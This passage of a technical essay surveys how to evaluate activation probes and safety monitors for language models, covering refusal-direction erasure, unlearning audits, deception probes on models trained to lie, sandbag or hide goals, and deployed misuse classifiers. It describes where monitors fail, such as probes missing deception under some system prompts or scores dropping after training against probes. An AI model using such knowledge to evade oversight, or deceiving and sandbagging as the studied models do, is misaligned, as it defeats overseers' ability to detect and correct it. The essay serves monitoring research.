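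He and colleagues also audited refusal in five models. The registered claim was that erasing some direction from the residual stream would stop a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Certification took 120 to 200 live requests per model. With the direction erased, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, down from between 65% and 91%. Adding a direction found in the same way made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

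The audit counted a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained any phrase from a list, so a garbled reply would have counted as a success for the erasure. An auditor could address this by also registering the claims that the replies remain coherent and that erasing a random direction barely changes the refusal rate.

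## What a failed probe shows

When a deception probe scores an AUROC of 0.5, the result shows only that probes from this family, trained on this data and applied at this layer and token position, did not find a sign of deception. The model's activations could still contain one at another layer, in a form too complicated for this family of probes, or in a form the probe could have learned from more labels.

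### Why a low score doesn't limit larger families

If every reader in a family V also belongs to a larger family U, the best reader in U is at least as good as the best in V, because U contains that reader too:

$$V \subseteq U \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_U(Y \mid R) \le H_V(Y \mid R).$$

Xu and colleagues call this property monotonicity. It also applies to the V-entropy without activations, so a larger family can lower both terms of V-information, and their difference can rise or fall. Suppose the label is yes or no with equal probability, and every reader in V has to give one answer a probability of 0.9. Without activations, the average loss is 1.74 bits. If the best reader with activations always favours the right answer, its loss is 0.15 bits, and V-information is about 1.6 bits, more than the label's entropy of 1 bit. Adding a reader that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5 lowers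 the loss without activations to 1 bit and V-information to 0.85 bits.

Ordinary probes avoid this problem because their adjustable constant makes the first term *H*(*Y*) for both families, so

$$I_U(R \to Y) \ge I_V(R \to Y).$$

The V-information of one family is therefore a lower limit for every larger family. If it is 0 bits, the developers learn nothing new about larger families from this limit, because V-information is never negative. The sampling bound doesn't help either, because it limits the error of the estimate for V and doesn't cover readers outside V.

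*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes a similar argument about pairs of inputs. If a probe gives two inputs different scores, their activations must differ, but if it gives them the same score, the activations may be identical or may differ in a way that the probe discards. Mahran concludes that a probe can certify the absence of a distinction only where it discards no information from the activations. A linear probe discards nearly all of that information because it reduces several thousand numbers to one.

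In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) report an experiment whose outcome depended on the probe family. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reporting one feature. When the second round of training could also change the compression, a linear probe's AUROC for that feature fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of it.

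### The ally and the rival

Scores far below 0.5 are also easy to misread. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes with every prompt, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

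Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards, in three separate runs, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then used linear probes to try to recover the true bit from the activations at the end of the prompt. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

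The labels explain how this can happen:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label. Fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other, and gives the same weights. On rival trials the labels are opposites. Swapping the labels reverses every pair that AUROC compares, so for the same scores

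$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A probe that scores 0.006 at detecting the truth therefore scores 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model computes.

A simplified calculation suggests when a probe will turn upside down like this. Let *t* be +1 or −1 depending on the true bit, let *a* be the same for the prescribed answer, and suppose the activations contain them as two numbers, α*t* and β*a*. On ally trials *t* equals *a*, so the two numbers always rise and fall together. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights then weights each number in proportion to its strength, and its score is proportional to α²*t* + β²*a*. On rival trials *a* = −*t*, which gives

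$$\alpha^2 t + \beta^2 a = (\alpha^2 - \beta^2)\,t.$$

The probe ranks rival trials correctly if the truth is the stronger signal, and in reverse if the answer is the stronger one. This fits Jayabahu's results across layers. In one run, the ally probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 one layer later, presumably as the answer came to dominate the activations. It also fits the results from two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally probes did not reverse the ranking, and scored 0.815 and 0.969.

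When the training data includes both kinds of trial, the prescribed answer differs from the true bit in about half of the data, so a probe for the prescribed answer would get the rival trials wrong. Also detecting whether the user is a rival wouldn't fix this, because the true bit depends on the product of answer and role, which a linear probe can't compute. The activations must therefore carry the true bit in some other form that a linear probe can read.

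An AUROC of 0.006 is also nearly as far from chance as a score can be. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem for accuracy, in work on erasing signs that a model has memorised a text. It reports that an edit can reverse a probe's output without removing the information, so that a probe fitted afterwards gets almost every label wrong. An auditor who relied on that probe's raw accuracy would conclude that the information had been erased, although the classes were still separable.

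In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe, which already scored 1.000 at layer 4, may only detect a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial then stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, so an auditor who looked only at early layers would have wrongly reported that the bit was absent. But no model in that version deceived rivals reliably, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 remains untested for a fact the model has to infer.

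The successful probe also trained on about 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. So the results show that a linear probe could extract the true bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. They also don't show that the model used the bit in this form. Adding the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Other researchers have reported deception probes that scored below chance on new kinds of traffic, and Jayabahu does not claim to explain those failures. The remedy is also hard to apply, because an operator who has never caught a model deceiving anyone has no labelled rival trials.

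### Refitted and frozen probes

An auditor comparing a model under different system prompts can fit a new probe for each prompt or keep one probe frozen. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, with 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals, and fit the frozen probe on ally trials under one of the wordings. Across the other 14, the frozen probe's AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

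The gap was widest on one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, so the standard test on data like the training data did not reveal the difference. An auditor with only the refitted probes would have thought that some wordings made the model hide the truth, although the frozen probe could still extract it under every wording.

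Freezing a probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu fitted probes on the version with a stated bit and applied them to the version with queues, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. If only the frozen probe fails, the information is still usable but may lie along a different direction. If only the refitted probe fails, the new fit has probably found a different property that matches the labels. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both the frozen and refitted results.

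### What linear erasure guarantees

For linear readers, absence can be proved. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear reader can beat the best constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every label. This holds for any loss that is convex in the reader's output, including cross-entropy, so when the averages are equal, V-information for linear readers is exactly zero.

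The proof that equal averages are enough takes one line. If μ is the shared average and ℓ is a convex loss, then for any weights *w* and constant *b*

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot R+b,\,Y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot \mathbb{E}[R\mid Y]+b,\,Y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot\mu+b,\,Y)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The right-hand side is the loss of a reader that gives the same output for every input, so using the activations does not lower the loss. Conversely, if the average activations for two labels differ, a reader that starts from the best constant guess can lower its cross-entropy by giving a small weight to the direction between them.

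LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. It replaces each vector *r* with

$$r - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the directions correlated with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. For a yes-or-no label, this takes out a single direction.

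The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers. In the earlier example where the label is the product of *a* and *b*, the activations for each label average to (0, 0), so the condition already holds and LEACE would change nothing. Yet a reader that can multiply recovers the label exactly. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. In the same example, a linear rule can still be right in three of the four cases.

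*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further gaps. First, the guarantee applies to the data used to fit the erasure. A fully trained linear probe has to score 0.5 on that data, so the score is no evidence about new data. Second, information can survive within subgroups. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Even after erasure with LEACE, chest-tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper proves that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, any edit that removes all linear information about the first, both overall and within each group defined by the second, also destroys the linear signal for the second.

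Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless the developers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the information in encrypted form. Researchers can still test an edit against several families of nonlinear probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) does this because one family may miss what another detects. On one dataset, a four-layer network reached 52.9% accuracy on the erased activations and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common label.

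A new probe is needed even after a linear edit. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed a probe's direction and found that a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

### Has the model unlearned it?

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private facts or instructions for making weapons. A developer who reports success is claiming that the information is absent from the model, and a common piece of evidence is a probe that does no better than chance at recovering it.

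*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested how good that evidence is by building models whose state was known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then set out to make them forget 48 of these people. For comparison, one version of each model never learned about the 48. Other versions only suppressed the facts, because Kaleem applied the unlearning to the upper layers and left the lower ones unchanged.

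The suppressed and never-taught versions answered questions about the 48 people almost equally badly, and their answers distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55. Probes on the last layer distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89. The probes therefore passed a positive control, since they could find hidden facts in models known to contain them.

Kaleem then applied two standard unlearning methods to the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B. NPO trains the model away from its old answers, and RMU pushes its activations on the unwanted material in a random direction. Judged by the probes, the facts were gone after both methods. Probes identified the forgotten cities 11% to 17% of the time after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% for the never-taught version.

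Two other tests gave a different result. When Kaleem retrained the models on half of the people they had been made to forget, the models' accuracy on the other half rose more than that of the version never taught about them, especially when RMU had been used for the unlearning. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to those that had stored the facts. A probe would miss this because it takes activations as input, not weights.

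The unlearned models also gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught version did. A model with no information about a person would not single out that person's birthplace for a low probability. Some of this drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no version had learned about, but the drop was larger for the people whose facts were unlearned. The models were small and the facts were simple and artificial, so the results may not carry over to large models. They still show that a probe can pass a positive control and miss what an unlearning method leaves behind.

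The never-taught version is also a better reference than chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes an image classifier retrained without one of its ten classes. The classifier never predicted the missing class, but a linear probe on its activations still identified it 45% of the time, presumably because features learned from the other nine classes also help describe the tenth. If a classifier that had undergone unlearning got the same score, an auditor who expected chance accuracy of 10% would wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed.

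The result also depends on what the probe has to predict. RMU had looked successful when linear probes had to choose among multiple-choice answers about hazardous biology. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out the answer, and recovered substantial hazardous content. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer. In another test, on news articles, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year of an event as 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders were trained on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested on the remaining 20%, so they may have learned some of the subject themselves. Training the same decoders on a model that was never taught the material would show how much they learned from those questions.

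### A checklist for absence claims

A good absence claim describes a search that would probably have found the information if it had been there.

| Check | What the developers do | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Run the same search on a model known to contain the information | Trusting a search that could not have found anything |
| Never-taught reference | Run it on a model that never had the information | Expecting the score to fall to chance |
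| Several families | Train linear, polynomial, neural-network and nearest-neighbour probes, and retrain them after any edit | Missing a form that one family can't extract |
| Several layers and positions | Repeat the search throughout the model | Looking before the model has computed the property, or where it is hard to extract |
| Learning curve | Plot loss on new data against the number of training labels | Confusing too few labels with missing information |
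| Labels that disagree | Include training cases where the property and its likely substitutes differ | Fitting a probe to the wrong property |

If the learning curve is still falling at the largest sample, the developers have too few labels to show that the information is absent. A flat curve is better evidence of absence, but a probe may need a minimum number of examples before it improves at all. The positive control helps because it shows roughly how many labels the same probe needed when the information was present.

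The size of the test set limits what a score of 0.5 can rule out. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058, so a result of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 0.6. With 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is 0.013. Trying many probes creates the opposite risk, that a useless probe will appear to work. Five families on 30 layers make 150 probes, and with the smaller test set the best of 150 useless probes could easily score above 0.6 by luck. Developers should therefore pick the best probe on validation data and report its score on a separate test set.

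## Testing a probe on the traffic it will monitor

A good score on a separate test set shows that a probe performs well on similar data. The exchanges the probe will monitor may include longer prompts, other kinds of lies and far fewer harmful cases. Accuracy, AUROC, description length and V-information all depend on the distribution of the data.

Suppose half the exchanges in a test set are harmful. The label then has an entropy of 1 bit, and a good family of probes might extract 0.7 bits. If only 1 in 10,000 exchanges in deployment is harmful, the label's entropy there is about 0.0015 bits, and no ordinary probe can extract more than that. The test result of 0.7 bits therefore doesn't apply to deployment traffic, so a certificate has to specify which traffic it covers.

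### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published a much-tested deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The probe's training data are simple factual statements, each appearing twice as the model's reply, once with instructions to pretend to be honest and once with instructions to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two copies using the activations on the reply. The developers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe receives "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

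The test settings were very different from these one-line facts. They included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96, and its reported recall, the share of deceptive cases it caught, was at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and reported a recall of 73.2% after correcting it. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the original AUROC couldn't reveal this problem.

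Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. They also wrote 57 other pairs of instructions. Some targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and others varied the wording.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

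The best universal probe gained only 0.032, while matched probes gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper estimate because the researchers chose each matched probe by its score on the same dataset they used to measure the gain. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that an operator who knows the type of deception in advance could often get some of this benefit.

The averages combine datasets with very different scores. When the model was explicitly told to lie, the original probe scored 0.984 and the best match 0.985. When it lied under pressure about facts it knew, the original scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best match 0.697. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Linear probes could therefore extract the information, but those trained on the simple facts did not learn the right direction.

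In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find better directions without collecting new labels. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and looked at the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. A language model described each direction from the examples at its two extremes and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 directions with the highest rating in two rounds and trained a new probe using only those directions.

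| Directions the probe may use | Insider-trading reports (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from the descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best subset found with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, which differs more from the role-play scenarios. The role-play data could have produced a much better sandbagging probe (last row) if the developers had known which directions to use.

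Richer training data may reduce the need for such choices. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. They tested probes trained on this data on agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), some of which were secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still improving with added training data when they reached the full set.

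Lies that come from training are a harder test than lies a model tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and read the models' written reasoning to check that they were aware of it. They scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven of these models and one they had trained themselves. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight and as low as 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since balanced accuracy requires a threshold and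 AUROC does not. The models' probabilities for admitting or denying the lie did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908, so the improvement may not depend on access to activations.

Even for a single model, a probe's detection rate can depend heavily on the system prompt. The eighth model promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and denied doing so. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% when it described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model behaves like a different character for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, an audit under the free-user prompt would have missed the goal even though the probe was working correctly.

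Results for one model may not apply to another either. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers. Probes for telling the two apart did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70% to 80% accurate on models with at least 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained for reasoning. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors across 31 models and also found better detection in more capable models, as long as the models were told to lie.

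### From a ranking to an alarm

An operator must choose a single threshold, usually a strict one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a drop over such a small part of the range has little effect on it.

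How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that is actually harmful. Suppose a monitor screens one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. With 90% recall, it catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, which is 9,999 false alarms. If π is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

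$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged exchanges to find one harmful one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms:

| Threshold | Caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% false positives, if recall stays at 90% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
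| 0.1% false positives, if the scores follow bell curves | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |

The last row accounts for the recall normally lost with a stricter threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.995, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 harmless exchanges.

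A probe's threshold may also fail to carry over even when its ranking does. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. At the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on instructed honesty and deception ranked these lies well, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of them. The researchers also set a separate threshold for each kind of lie, so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers in that setting. With these thresholds, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

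A probe with a low false-positive rate per step can still raise false alarms on many tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of harmless steps exceeded them. If errors on different steps were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower this figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test steps themselves, so the false-positive rate on new tasks could be higher.

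### Why bits don't determine the number of false alarms

V-information doesn't settle the number of false alarms, because different combinations of recall and false-positive rate can give the same number of bits. Suppose the activations give a linear probe one usable signal, which is either on or off. It is on for a share *r* of harmful exchanges and a share *f* of harmless ones. If half of the test set is harmful, V-information for linear probes is

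$$I = h\!\left(\frac{r+f}{2}\right) - \frac{h(r)+h(f)}{2},$$

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The formula gives the same value if *r* becomes 1 − *f* and *f* becomes 1 − *r*, which amounts to swapping the two kinds of error. Monitors A and B differ in this way:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10% |
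| V-information on the balanced test set | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| V-information with 100 harmful exchanges in a million | 0.00055 bits | 0.00032 bits |
| Harmful exchanges caught in a million | 90 | 99 |
| False alarms in a million | 9,999 | 99,990 |

The test set gives the operator no reason to prefer either monitor, but B produces ten times as many false alarms in service. Measuring V-information at the real base rate distinguishes them, but it doesn't determine the number of alarms, because different combinations of recall (*r*) and false-positive rate (*f*) can give the same value. For most probes, the operator can also choose a threshold, which changes *r* and *f* but not V-information. The generalised version of V-information that assigns a penalty to each kind of error comes closer to what the operator needs to know, but it also requires the base rate.

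### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Longer prompts were the hardest change in traffic for the cyber-misuse probes that Kramár and colleagues developed. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, some of which contained a request for help with a cyberattack.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
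|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest-scoring tokens when tested | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe applied to windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking only the highest scores avoids the dilution of averaging, but a prompt with a million harmless tokens has many chances for one of them to score high by accident. The windowed probe takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. This made it nearly as good as a probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

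Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed probe for further tests. At one fixed threshold, it missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. A single recall figure for "cyberattacks" would depend mostly on how many of each kind the test set contained.

To choose the threshold, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. This looks as though it favours users over security, but harmless requests are far more common than attacks. If a missed attack costs *c*ₘ and a false alarm costs *c*ᶠ, the expected cost per request is

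$$\pi\, c_m\,(1-r) + (1-\pi)\,c_f\, f.$$

The weight on false positives is ten times the weight on misses when (1 − π)*c*ᶠ = 10π*c*ₘ. If 1 in 10,000 requests were an attack, these weights would imply that one missed attack is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. An operator with a different base rate would need different weights to express the same preference.

The team also paired the probe with a prompted classifier, a version of Gemini given the text and instructions for judging it. Prompts with very low probe scores pass, prompts with very high scores count as attacks, and the prompted classifier judges the rest. One such pairing did better on the combined error measure than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty intervals overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

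### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on activations from all the model's layers scores the exchange as the model writes its answer. The score is a moving average over recent tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger the probe. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

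Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one uses extra computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. The whole system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange.

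The refusal rate also sets an upper bound on the false-positive rate, since at most 0.05% of the traffic can have been false alarms. But if the base rate were 1 in 10,000, as in the worked example, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. Recall can't be measured on real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged. The evidence on recall came from people Anthropic asked to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, but no single strategy that obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions.

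The second stage adds the most when it makes different mistakes from the first. On attempted attacks, the scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with a classifier's. Combining a probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. In the worked example, if a second stage cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the harmful exchanges it received, the pair would catch 81 harmful exchanges and raise about 100 false alarms. The second stage would clear far fewer false alarms if both stages tended to make mistakes on the same harmless exchanges.

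### The cost of monitoring high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training data were synthetic, and the test data came from six other sources. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as monitors built from medium-sized language models. The probes used roughly a million times less computation than those monitors, not counting the activations, which the monitored model computes anyway.

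At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be suitable on its own where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe also reacted to individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

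Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probes. With more examples, the probes overtook the best prompted language model on AUROC. Collecting a small sample of real traffic may therefore be a better use of effort than refining the synthetic data.

Their method of combining monitors would need adjusting for rare harms. It sends a language model the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median. Half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the two classes overlap. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median is the score of a typical harmless exchange, and the language model would review cases that were never in doubt. An operator would do better to use labelled cases to choose which range of scores to send on, as Google DeepMind did, or to send on everything above a threshold, as Anthropic did.

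### When the model changes

A probe depends on the exact directions in which a model encodes information, and further training can change those directions. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four safety-related labels on two models, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. After quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on specialised data, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests.

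The label mattered as much as the kind of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the tests for detecting personal information, but in only 8% of the tests for distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Recall could also fall substantially when AUROC changed little. For high-stakes requests, the median drop in AUROC was 0.014, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

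The information usually survived these updates, since newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance. Operators may not need new labels to repair a probe, though they still need labelled cases to confirm that the repair has worked. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Fitting a linear map with a shift between the old and new models' activations on the same inputs restored the probes in all nine cases tested. In a targeted test, Duan likewise repaired all 111 degraded probes without labels.

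Training a model against a probe can also change what the probe reads. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, where probe scores fell after reinforcement learning with a probe-based penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found the same for fine-tuning. This doesn't always happen. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), retraining the probe after the model's training left the measured rates of undetected deception essentially unchanged.

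### A test procedure

1. **Describe the traffic.** State which model, system prompts, languages and prompt lengths the certificate covers, and whether the probe scores exchanges, steps or whole conversations. Estimate the base rate, or give a range if nobody knows it.

2. **Freeze the monitor.** Fix the probe's weights, the layer, the way it combines tokens and the threshold before opening the test data. Choose the threshold on validation data.

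3. **Hold out whole scenarios.** If 500 transcripts come from one insider-trading story, put all of them in training or all of them in testing. A random split would let the probe learn the details of the story. For a deception probe, hold out entire kinds of deception as well.

4. **Report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.** Give separate results for each kind of traffic, with the number of cases and a text-only baseline. If a probe catches 90 of 100 harmful cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Low false-positive rates need much larger samples. Even with no false alarms at all, it takes about 3,000 harmless examples to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 33,000 to show that it is below 0.009%.

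5. **Convert the rates into alarms.** Multiply them by the expected traffic and check that the reviewers or the second-stage monitor can handle the result. Then run the monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything, and compare the number of alarms with the prediction. A large difference means that the test data did not resemble the traffic.

6. **Recheck after every model update.** Run the frozen probe and threshold on the updated model with the same labelled cases. If recall has fallen or false alarms have risen, repair or retrain the probe, choose a new threshold on validation data, and repeat the test on cases that played no part in the repair.

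## Choosing the standard and writing the certificate

A monitor that has passed these tests has a measured recall, a false-positive rate and an expected number of alarms. These figures may be enough for an operator, but a researcher who wants to know what the model computes needs different evidence, and so does an auditor looking for hidden goals. Much of the disagreement about probes comes from judging one kind of claim by the standard for another.

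### The candidate standards

Pimentel and colleagues judge activations by the best probe that anyone can train on them, because a weak probe can miss most of the information they contain, as the linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 did. They accept the objection that a perfect probe would find whatever the prompt determines, even in an untrained network. Their standard therefore can't show what a network has computed. It is still the right standard for claims that information is absent, because failing to find it with weak probes is little evidence that it isn't there.

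Xu et al. and Hewitt et al. choose the probe family first and then measure V-information. This suits an operator, who gains nothing from a signal that the deployed kind of monitor can't extract. The operator's choice of monitor also determines the family, which leaves researchers little room to pick whichever family gives the answer they want. But the operator still has to test the deployed probe, because it may be worse than the best one in the family.

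Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and Hewitt and colleagues' conditional gain both guard against probe scores that come from something trivial. Conditional gain is the better standard for a monitor because it measures what the activations add to a stated baseline, while selectivity can rise just because words become harder to identify, as in ELMo's second layer. An operator who already has a text monitor needs to know whether a second monitor would catch anything new. If the operator has only one monitor, catching an attack is useful even if the text alone would have revealed it.

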